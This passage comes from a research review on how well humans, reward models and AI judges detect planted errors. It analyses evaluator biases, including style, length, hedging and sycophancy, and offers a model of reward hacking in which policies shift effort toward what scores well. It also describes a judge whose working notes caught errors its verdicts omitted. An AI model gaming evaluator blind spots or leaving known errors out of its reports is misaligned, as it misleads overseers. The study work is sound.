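The comparison with expert labels also has limits. The experts were the researchers themselves, who expected assertive wording to mislead people and could presumably recognise it. They describe their labels as useful but not strictly unbiased. The 300 responses were split among five wordings, with about 60 each, so the 24.6% and 12.5% in the table represent only about 14 and 6 responses. The hidden instructions also changed the content of the responses. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. A design with planted errors would have prevented this.

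The crowd's poor performance also reflects its working conditions. Workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 per pair of responses, and their median earnings were over £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes on a pair, which isn't long enough to look up many facts.

### How often people catch errors in newer tests

Two experiments from 2026 report both error rates, so their results can go on the same scale.

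*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare. Each judged 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a standard critical thinking test. The researchers had changed the final yes-or-no conclusion in seven of the answers and left the reasoning intact, so an attentive reader could find the error without specialist knowledge. Participants rejected an estimated 25% of the short wrong answers, 54% of the medium-length ones and 31% of the long ones.

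Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge ten assertions each. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. One function returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. A wrong assertion for it keeps duplicates from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it requires [1, 1], when the correct result is [1]. The wrong assertions were real mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Programmers recognized 74% of correct assertions as correct but only 49% of incorrect ones as incorrect, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

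| Study | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Equivalent accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | 74% | 51% | 67% |
| Friedman and colleagues, short answers | 72% | 75% | 47% |
| Friedman and colleagues, medium answers | 81% | 46% | 76% |
| Friedman and colleagues, long answers | 80% | 69% | 59% |

The last column shows the result of applying the signal detection formula to the published rates. By this measure, only the errors in medium-length answers reached the 75% threshold. With short answers, participants accepted wrong conclusions about as often as right ones, so they did about as well as guessing. The differences between lengths are uncertain because each of the three length groups had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, and one difficult question could produce the pattern. The 95% interval for the rate of catching errors is 13% to 42% for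 short answers and 36% to 71% for medium ones.

Specialists judging work in their own field also miss many errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of these four. At least 13 physicians missed each one, and only one physician addressed them all. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. This test was closer to real work than the other two because most of the drafts were sound and the physicians had to edit them rather than grade them. Both differences probably make errors easier to miss.

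Nahar and colleagues found that people detect large errors more readily than small ones. Without search results, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.98 on a five-point scale, slightly wrong answers at 3.66 and badly wrong ones at 3.01. The drop for a slight error was less than half a standard deviation of participants' average ratings. Participants were also less confident about slightly wrong answers than about badly wrong ones, so they may have sensed a problem that they couldn't identify. The researchers created the two levels of error by instructing language models to write worse answers and did not measure the size of each error, so the ratings don't establish how large an error must be for people to notice it.

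The newest model in these experiments is the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes may be harder to find. This matters less for planted errors, such as a reversed conclusion, because they don't depend on how good the model is.

### Agreement on where the errors are

Researchers often ask annotators to mark the exact words that are wrong, and treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. The agreement is usually low. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in translations of news articles, most of them produced by machine. Comparing two translators' marks character by character gave an F1 score between 0.31 and 0.35. If both translators mark the same amount of text, F1 is the share of one translator's marked text that the other also marked.

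An agreement score of about a third has several possible explanations. Each translator may find a random third of the errors and mark nothing else. Each may find every error but also mark twice as much correct text, in different places. Or they may all find the same errors but disagree about where each one begins and how serious it is. Missed errors would suggest a high threshold and spurious marks a high rate of false alarms, while disagreements about boundaries would suggest neither. Low agreement is evidence against all the errors being obvious and all the translators being careful, but it isn't enough to estimate a threshold.

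Riley and colleagues also had translators review texts that had already been marked for errors. Translators who reviewed their own work deleted about 10% of their marks and added another 30% for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. Between a quarter and a third of the errors in their final versions were missing from their first. When translators reviewed a colleague's marks, the share was over 40%. Missed errors thus explain much of the disagreement, even among professionals who do this work regularly.

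The researchers also inserted fake error marks on text where no translator had found an error. Reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one translator kept 79%. Fake marks are an easy way to measure false alarms when nobody knows all the true errors.

In the hotel study, false alarms were the larger problem. Schmidtová and colleagues used F1 scores to measure how well two workers' error marks agreed. When any overlap between marks counted, the score was 0.28 for hotels with short descriptions and 0.34 for those with long ones. When the workers also had to name the same type of error, the scores were 0.11 and 0.20. Agreement was better on long descriptions, although false alarms were more common there. The researchers suspect that workers marked statements as errors when they couldn't quickly find them in the source text. If both workers fail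 to find the same statement, they will agree that it is an error even though the source supports it.

People also agree when they all overlook the same thing. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the workers' agreement about false facts was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second experiment, with workers from the same website, suggests that such workers miss most false facts.

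### What improves detection

The best evidence for tools comes from Nahar and colleagues, who randomly assigned 560 people to three conditions. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and the third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of it.

| Condition | Correct | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
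| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

People rated correct answers 0.32 points higher than slightly wrong ones without a search, 0.62 points higher with supplied search results, and 0.74 points higher when they ran their own search. Searching made them more doubtful of wrong answers and more trusting of right ones. About nine in ten searches turned up a correct answer, so the benefit may be smaller for questions that the web answers badly. Making the search compulsory may also have helped. Workers in the studies by Hosking and colleagues and Schmidtová and colleagues were only advised to look things up, and many apparently didn't.

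Extra text from a model is a less reliable aid. Kaufman and colleagues put an explanatory comment next to most of the assertions, and on average the comments did not improve judgment. Inaccurate or incomplete comments cut the odds of a correct judgment by 42% compared with exact ones. They also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. Arguments for both sides may work better. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw a model's arguments for each of two answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong.

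Expertise helps raters notice errors in their own field. In a small pretest for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification with three planted problems. All three readers noticed an ethical problem, but only the programmer noticed a flaw that would let attackers tamper with the database. None fully identified a logical contradiction. Three readers are far too few to estimate a detection rate. The physicians who missed two thirds of the flawed drafts also show that relevant training is not enough.

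None of these experiments varied only the time limit. The translators' second pass came closest, but it combined extra time with a fresh look. A second look can be very effective when the reviewer knows what the text should say. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician checking such a note can usually compare it with their memory of the consultation, whereas a rater checking a model's answer often has to find the right answer first.

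## Testing reward models and AI judges

Researchers can use planted errors to test both human raters and automatic evaluators. A reward model scores each response independently, so researchers can give it the same error in many versions of the same answer. They still have to verify that the planted error is actually wrong.

### How RM-Bench separates errors from style

RM-Bench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer. Most of the answers come from a single model, GPT-4o, so the right ones don't stand out because of the habits of the model that wrote them. For 129 general questions, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and annotators confirmed the errors. For 529 mathematics problems and 228 programming tasks, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept one that passed an automatic check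 and one that failed. In the other 441 prompts, which concern safety, the right answer either refuses a harmful request that the wrong one complies with, or helps with a harmless request that the wrong one refuses.

GPT-4o tends to write long answers with headings and bullet points. The researchers had it remove the formatting from each answer to make a second version, then summarise the second version to make a third. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

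| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer long, plain | Wrong answer long, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer short | normal | hard | hard |
| Right answer long, plain | easy | normal | hard |
| Right answer long, formatted | easy | easy | normal |

Accuracy in each cell is the share of prompts for which the right answer gets the higher score. Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average of the three cells with that label. A reward model that favours length or formatting gains accuracy on the easy comparisons and loses it on the hard ones.

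The control over style is good but not perfect. In the general questions, the long wrong answers are about 16% longer than the long right ones, so even the normal comparisons slightly favour the wrong answer if a reward model rewards length. The short versions of these answers average only 40 tokens, against 350 to 400 for the long plain ones, and could be too brief to include the planted error.

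The scores for Schrödinger's cat show how a reward model can fail both kinds of comparison. The correct account (4.48) has only a 50.2% chance of beating the copy with one wrong word (4.47). It has a 45.5% chance of beating the longer wrong copy (4.66), calculated as 1 / (1 + exp(0.18)).

Accuracy counts the first comparison as a success and the second as a failure, although both are close to a coin toss. In training, the size of the reward gap matters. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the best possible policy would barely favour the correct account over the short wrong one, but it would raise the odds of the longer wrong account over the correct one by a factor of 6.

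### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average accuracy, 70.1%, but scored only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing. It scored 28.4% on hard mathematics comparisons and 30.7% on hard programming comparisons. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that the researchers used as a reward model, scored higher on the hard comparisons, at 69.4%, but only 57.5% on the easy ones. This is apparently because it favored plainer answers, which helped it on the hard comparisons.

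Reward models have improved greatly since then. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a series of them on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had checked. An experimental version scored 93.5% on the hard comparisons. Two later systems come fairly close to that score. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a judge that writes a rubric for each pair of responses, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a reward model that can score a response directly or reason about it first.

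The curve from the threshold calculations can convert these scores into typical differences in quality and style, in units of the evaluator's noise, t. The log-odds of normal accuracy give the difference in quality between right and wrong answers. Half the difference between the log-odds of easy and hard accuracy gives the style advantage.

| Evaluator | Easy | Normal | Hard | Quality gap | Style advantage |
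|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.1t | 1.1t |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024 test) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.7t | −0.3t |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, experimental version (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 3.4t | 0.5t |
| Open Rubric System (2026) | 96.6% | 94.1% | 86.2% | 2.8t | 0.8t |
| Fast-Slow Thinking RM, slow mode (2026) | 89.5% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 2.0t | 0.1t |

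For the 2024 leader, the typical RM-Bench error was at the 75% threshold of 1.1t, and better style counted as much as correctness. For the 2025 model, the same errors are about three times the threshold. The 2026 reward model's slow mode has almost no bias toward length or formatting, but it discriminates less finely than the other two recent systems. These figures are summaries, because RM-Bench errors vary a lot in size.

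A reward model can also improve on the hard comparisons without getting better at detecting errors. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, retrained a reward model after reweighting its training pairs. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and normal accuracy changed little, from 70.6% to 69.1%. By the same calculation, the style advantage fell from 1.1t to 0.4t and the quality gap from 0.9t to 0.8t. Reweighting removed most of the style bias but changed the threshold little.

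General-purpose language models also do fairly well as judges on this benchmark. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested several on a sample of 1,350 RM-Bench comparisons. GPT-5.6 chose the right answer 88.4% of the time without reasoning first, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 80.7% of the time. But GPT-5.6's accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one. A larger model isn't always a better judge. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5% for its method with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, but 84.2% with a 122-billion-parameter one.

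RM-Bench has been public since 2024, so part of the improvement could come from developers choosing methods that scored well on it. The benchmark also varies only length and formatting, and an evaluator can learn to ignore both while still responding to confidence or flattery.

### Biases that RM-Bench doesn't vary

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such biases in five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the released 8-billion-parameter Llama version, which averages 92.8% on RM-Bench. The other two are a strong model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older, weaker one based on DeBERTa.

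To test the effect of length, the researchers took school mathematics problems and paired a wrong solution of about 184 words first with a correct one of about 171 words, then with a correct one of about 477. The older model did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, but favoured the correct ones when they were long. Several newer models had the opposite bias, choosing the wrong solution more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

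The bias against uncertainty was large. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with the hedge, the reverse of what a developer would want. Ratings from the workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues, who overlooked false facts in assertive text, would push a reward model in the same direction.

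Moving the correct answer to different positions in a multiple-choice list also shifted results by 2% to 28%.

The test for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, used only questions that a reward model had already got right, and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then favoured that wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 did so in 31%, despite its high RM-Bench score. Each model had ranked the same answers correctly without the suggestion, so these were not ordinary failures to tell right answers from wrong ones.

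The last effect was a preference for the writing of particular language models. The researchers measured how much more probable a text was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated that with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. The researchers roughly estimated that this preference accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average and 4% to 16% in the stronger cases.

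Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from that list. The researchers averaged the lists for wordy correct solutions, averaged those for concise correct ones, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction, p, that roughly stands for wordiness. Before the model computes a score, they subtract the part of h that lies along p:

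h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

The same procedure works for hedging and for the position of an answer. It needs only a set of contrasting examples.

The correction reduced the length and uncertainty biases in all five models and the position bias in three. In the older model, the correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell from 0.61 to 0.07. After the correction for uncertainty, every model scored the unhedged answer higher when it could rank the answers correctly and the hedged answer higher when it could not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% before any correction to 69.3% with all three applied. A statistical test ruled out a loss of 5 points or more, which is a lenient threshold.

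A single direction can also carry useful information. The researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether each model preferred high confidence on the questions it could answer. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model after the full correction, but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. A half-strength correction preserved the correlation in the second model. The correction failed for sycophancy because whenever it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also made something else worse, such as by reducing agreement with right ones.

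Even a successful correction for length bias does little to improve a reward model's ability to tell better answers from worse ones. When the reward models had to pick the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, the correction reduced the average correlation with length from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing the bias does not enable a reward model to check the arithmetic.

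### AI judges looking for planted errors

Reasoning helps AI judges check answers. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with one right and one wrong answer each, Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 chose correctly 84.4% of the time without reasoning and 93.1% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94.7% with reasoning. But these judges only had to choose between two short answers, one of which was known to be wrong. A judge reading a long document has to find the error first, and the best evidence on how well judges do this comes from tests in which researchers plant errors in scientific papers.

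Results vary widely with the model. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* planted 145 errors in 55 machine learning manuscripts and had two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review them. Together they caught 12.1% of the errors. When also prompted to compare the abstract with the results and the text with the figures, they caught 22.2%. In text-only reviews with the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. Neither model ever detected a reversed trend. Both were well behind the best models of 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about AI judges in general.

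*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of stronger models, with 357 errors in 30 recent papers. The table shows the share of errors each model found in the astrophysics papers, first with a one-sentence request for a referee report and then with 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
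|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The detailed instructions tripled Gemini's detection rate but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5's detection rate with these instructions was 81.1%. A developer therefore can't assume that telling a judge to verify its material will help if it already does so.

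This test is also one of the few to grade errors by severity. Subtle numerical errors include a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, and blatant ones include percentages that add up to more than 100%. Detection rates rose with severity for almost every system. Most systems had a false positive rate below 10% on unaltered copies of the papers, so the high detection rates don't come from flagging everything. The severity labels are not comparable between kinds of error, though, so a judge that finds subtle numerical errors may still miss blatant errors of another kind.

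Misreported citations were the hardest errors to catch in astrophysics. No single model caught more than about 22% of them, since a judge can't check what another paper found without knowing or reading it. A system that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 46.7%. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better, the best model caught nearly 60% without retrieval. Tools also helped with numerical errors. In astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79.1% of these from reading alone and 91.1% when it could also run code.

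Omissions are even harder to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. All the systems combined, including two commercial review tools, caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, such as a missing statement that a study had reported all its measures. Running the same model again found nothing new, so a model's misses are mostly consistent rather than random. Combining models helped because they miss partly different errors.

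Litvak did not measure false alarms, and there could be many. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. Without reasoning, it made 704 comments and caught 66. Some of the other comments surely concern real weaknesses in the original papers, but nobody checked them.

Tests with especially difficult errors give lower rates. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert errors that undermine a paper's main claims, then discarded any that the same model could find again. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors remained. GPT-5 did best of the five models tested on the final 713 errors, locating 39.1% with ten guesses per error and 19.2% with three. Because the filter left errors near the limit of what 2025 models could find, these rates are far too low to use as estimates for ordinary mistakes.

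In a test for *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a reviewer built on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, also caught fewer contradictions when the conflicting passages were farther apart. It caught 35% when they were closest together, about 8% at moderate distances and none at the greatest. Human raters face a similar problem when they have to remember one passage while reading another.

A judge with a low detection rate may have noticed some errors that it didn't report. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested review systems on 115 papers from an existing dataset, each with one planted logical error. Systems built on a large Qwen model reported 15% to 21% of the errors, and a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for reviewing reported 27%. Some of the errors that the smaller model didn't report appeared in its working notes. When a judge's verdicts are used to train a policy, an error left out of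 the verdict can't affect the policy, even if the judge noticed it.

The wording of a test can distort its results. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, told six models how many errors a passage contained and varied the number. Raising the stated number by four made the GPT and Claude models report between 3.3 and 3.7 more errors in the same text, while the counts from two Gemini models hardly changed. When GPT-4o was told to expect six errors in a passage that had four, it reported one real error and made up five. Stating the true number improved the models' error counts much more than their corrections. A fair test therefore doesn't reveal the number of errors and gives credit only for those the judge correctly identifies.

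A model can also judge well for one purpose and poorly for another. *RankJudge* (2026), which ranks judges by how well they compare conversations, places Gemini 3.1 Pro first, ahead of GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.7 below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in the astrophysics papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the weakest of the three models that Zubeldia and colleagues compared. To know a judge's threshold, a developer has to measure it on the kinds of responses and errors that will occur in training.

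### What a high average can hide

Many older benchmarks take the better response in each pair from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. This saves work because nobody has to insert errors deliberately, but it makes the differences between the paired responses much larger than those that matter in training.

Suppose an evaluator has a threshold of four factual errors, so t is about 3.6 errors. If the strong model's answers contain ten fewer errors than the weak model's, the evaluator picks the better answer 94% of the time, but if two answers differ by only one error, it does so just 57% of the time. During training, the competing answers come from the same policy, so small differences are common, and the 94% figure doesn't measure how accurately the evaluator judges them.

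Style makes the problem worse, since stronger models usually also write in a more polished style. A reward model that can't detect errors at all but adds 3t to the reward for the strong model's style would score 95% on such a benchmark. If the wrong answers had that style instead, it would score 5%.

Something similar happened with RewardBench, which was for years the standard benchmark for reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report scores on both benchmarks for eight older reward models.

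| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 54.0% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0% | 45.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1% | 49.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4% | 55.8% |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 90.2% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0% | 56.9% |

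The three models with the lowest RewardBench scores have the three highest hard scores. Anyone who chose a reward model by its RewardBench score would have tended to pick one that was easily misled by style.

RM-Bench's own average has a similar weakness. The 2024 leader's 70.1% is the average of 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on general questions, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on programming. Telling a refusal from a harmful answer doesn't take fine discrimination, so the safety score raises the average without measuring whether the reward model can detect small errors. A developer who used this reward model to train a programming model would have relied on judgments that were barely better than chance, and much worse than chance when the buggy program looked more polished.

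More importantly, a benchmark should predict how well policies trained with a reward model will perform. Liu and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of policies trained with those models, and found a correlation of 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. The comparison used only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level. RM-Bench is probably the better guide, but even a good test of an evaluator only partly predicts what a policy will learn from it.

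## Predicting where a policy will put its effort

A benchmark tests an evaluator on responses someone else chose. In training, the policy writes the responses, and each update makes the kinds that score well more common, so small errors in the score can add up in one direction. Engineers who optimise designs in simplified simulations have the same problem, but they can at least build the winning design and test it.

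### What goes wrong in coarse simulators

A physics simulator computes motion in short time steps and registers nothing that happens between them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve virtual creatures by copying the best performers with random changes. In one story, the creatures were soft robots made of small cells, and the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Over the generations, the robots shrank to just a few cells. Their time steps were then so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells back out, which gave the robots free energy, and they vibrated swiftly across the ground. To stop this, the researchers raised the minimum size, damped contact with the ground and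 changed how the simulator chose its time step.

Random changes made some of the creatures smaller, the simulator overrated those, and selection kept them. The creatures knew nothing about time steps. Training on an evaluator's scores can likewise exploit a blind spot without the policy intending it.

A simulator can also be wrong in more ordinary ways. For *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design small motorised robots to cross obstacles such as ramps, gaps and ropes. The first simulator relied on published data about the parts. The researchers built all fifteen designs that passed in it, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres gripped less than they did in the simulator, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears slipped out of mesh. A friction pin that held 24.5 newton-millimetres of torque in the simulator held only 4.5 in reality. The simulator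 was so inaccurate that its results would probably have been wrong for most robots, optimised or not, so the 15 failures don't show how much the search for high scores contributed.

An AI agent then requested measurements of the parts and adjusted the simulator to match videos of real runs. With the new simulator, 73% of the designs that passed at the two easier levels also crossed the real course. After the agents watched videos of the failures and redesigned those robots, the figure rose to 93%.

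Like simulators, evaluators replace a demanding test with a simpler score that ignores some differences. Optimisation then favours designs or responses that the score overrates. The shrinking creatures' size determined how coarsely the simulator treated them, and a policy's responses can likewise affect how well an evaluator checks them. For instance, the AI reviewer in *Beyond Imitation* caught fewer contradictions when the conflicting passages were farther apart, so a policy that writes longer answers may raise the evaluator's threshold for detecting them.

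The main difference is how easily we can check the score. Building and testing 135 robots took the RoboBuilder team an estimated 240 hours, but each test showed whether the robot had crossed. A legal memo has to be checked by another person, who also has a threshold. Programs and mathematical proofs are closer to the robots, since running a program or checking a proof can show whether it is correct. Simulators also have a setting for coarseness. An engineer can usually halve the time step, see whether the result changes, and know how much more computation the extra precision takes. Evaluators have no such setting, though more time or more reasoning helps some of them with some errors.

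### Measuring the shortfall before training

If a better but more expensive score exists, a developer can estimate the damage before optimising anything. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, did this for genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that make a cell compute a simple logical function. A cheap simulator picks its favourite design, and a more expensive reference model then scores that design and all the alternatives:

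fidelity regret = best reference score of any design − reference score of the cheap simulator's favourite

Dividing by the range of reference scores scales the regret from 0 (the favourite is the best design) to 1 (it is the worst). Flynn computed this regret exactly for 21,362 designs in 72 test cases. The average was 0.369, and 25 cases were at 0.5 or higher. Picking a valid design at random has an expected regret of 0.541, so the low-compute simulator was better than nothing on average but useless or harmful in many cases.

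The regret also depended on what the reference measured. For one set of yeast genes, average regret was 0.113 when the reference measured the quality of the circuit's signal and 0.801 when it measured the burden on the cell's growth. The low-compute simulator doesn't represent that burden, and it tended to select genes that the burden model penalises.

A matched comparison shows that optimisation alone did not cause the higher regret. Language models proposed designs, and Flynn scored the same selections against two references. When the design that the low-compute simulator ranked highest scored poorly on the reference, more optimisation raised average regret from 0.558 to 0.674. When that design was also the best on the reference, more optimisation lowered average regret from 0.313 to 0.199.

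The measure would transfer to language models fairly directly. A developer could sample 64 responses to a prompt, let the evaluator pick one, and have experts score all 64. The measure can reveal problems that pairwise accuracy understates. In the Schrödinger's cat example from RM-Bench, the reward model ranked the correct account above one wrong account and below the other, so it got half the comparisons right. But it scored a wrong account highest, so if both wrong accounts are equally bad, the regret is 1, the maximum.

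Flynn could list every design, but a developer can only sample the policy's current responses. A kind of response that never appeared among the 64 may become common with further training. Flynn's reference could also be wrong, because it combined laboratory measurements of separate genes without testing whole circuits.

Rescoring designs with a reference can be worthwhile even when the reference is imperfect. Flynn compared ways to divide a fixed budget between a simulator and a reference that uses more of the budget per evaluation. The simulator alone gave an average excess regret of 0.305. Spending about a third of the budget on rescoring the simulator's top designs with the reference cut this to 0.016. Spending the whole budget on the reference gave 0.034, because it left too few evaluations for a thorough search. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since Flynn chose the one-third share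 using the same cases.

### The multitask model

Regret measures how much quality is lost, but not which features of a response will gain or lose. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives an economic theory of this problem for workers who have several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more but lower-quality goods, or neglect their machines. Teachers paid by test results may stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills that the tests cover.

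In one version of the model, a building contractor divides limited attention between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and qualities such as courtesy and care over details, which the customer can't. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, moves all of the contractor's attention to that goal. If the unmeasured work is essential, the customer is better off paying a fixed wage, because the contractor is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

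The same arithmetic can describe how training changes a policy, even though a policy has no wages and no preference for leisure. "Effort" here means the share of a limited response, or of a limited amount of training change, that goes into one feature. A fixed wage corresponds to leaving the score out of training, so the policy keeps whatever accuracy it already has.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted the model to AI training. Each feature i of a response has a true weight w, which is how much the developer values it, and a reward weight r, which is how much the evaluator's score rises when the feature improves. A third number, λ, runs from 0 to 1 and sets how far the score, rather than the developer's real aims, determines the policy's behaviour. The distortion index compares the weight that a feature effectively has in training with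 the weight it should have:

D = ( λr + (1 − λ)w ) / w

If the evaluator can't detect a feature, r is zero and D is 1 − λ, its lowest possible value. Wang and Huang prove that such features never receive more effort than they should, and generally receive less.

They also propose computing D before training, so that a developer knows which features to watch. For a reward model, they suggest getting r from the gradient of the score. The gradient shows how the score responds to changes in the model's inputs, but accuracy is not one of those inputs, so in practice it is easier to change one feature of a response and rescore it. In the cat example, using the wrong term lowered the score by 0.01 and an extra clause raised it by 0.19. If a developer valued the right term ten times as much as the clause, and the score fully determined the policy's behaviour, D for the clause would be 190 times D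 for the term. One prompt is not enough to estimate either number, but the same calculation over a few hundred prompts would give a useful forecast.

λ is harder to measure. Wang and Huang suggest comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation. But a policy that has learned to sound confident probably sounds confident everywhere, so this comparison could put λ near zero even if the evaluator's preferences had shaped the policy completely. Comparing the policy before and after training would be more informative.

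### A worked example

Suppose a policy has 100 units of effort to divide between accuracy and style. Returns diminish, so each feature improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and true quality is

0.8 × √(accuracy effort) + 0.2 × √(style effort)

With square-root returns, the best split of effort is proportional to the squares of the weights, 0.64 to 0.04, so accuracy gets 94 units and style gets 6.

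Now suppose the evaluator registers a quarter of any gain in accuracy and all of any gain in style. Both reward weights are then 0.2. If training follows the score completely, accuracy and style get 50 units each. The measured score rises by 17%, from 2.43 to 2.83, while true quality falls by 14%, from 8.25 to 7.07.

| Accuracy gains registered | Effort on accuracy | Effort on style | Measured score | True quality |
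|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 94 | 6 | no change | no change |
| half | 80 | 20 | +2% | −2% |
| a quarter | 50 | 50 | +17% | −14% |
| a tenth | 14 | 86 | +71% | −41% |
| none | 0 | 100 | +312% | −76% |

An evaluator that misses half of the accuracy gains lowers true quality by only 2% here, so a moderately coarse evaluator may do little harm. The losses grow quickly once style counts for as much as accuracy in the score.

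If the evaluator detected only a quarter of the gains in both features, the split would stay at 94 to 6. A threshold that is equally high for every feature slows training without changing how the policy divides its effort. To predict where effort will go, a developer therefore needs to compare the thresholds for different features, which a single overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

The same point shows that Wang and Huang misinterpret their index. By their rule, a feature gets more effort than it should when its D is above 1 and less when its D is below 1. In the example, D is 0.25 for accuracy and exactly 1 for style, yet style's effort rises from 6 to 50. Only the relative values of D matter, and in this example any feature with a D above about 0.34 gains effort. A feature with a higher D also doesn't necessarily get more effort than one with a lower D. In the "half" row, accuracy has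 the lower D but gets four times as much effort as style.

The result also depends on how strongly training follows the score. With λ at 0.5 instead of 1, accuracy would keep 86 units in the "quarter" row and true quality would fall by only 1%.

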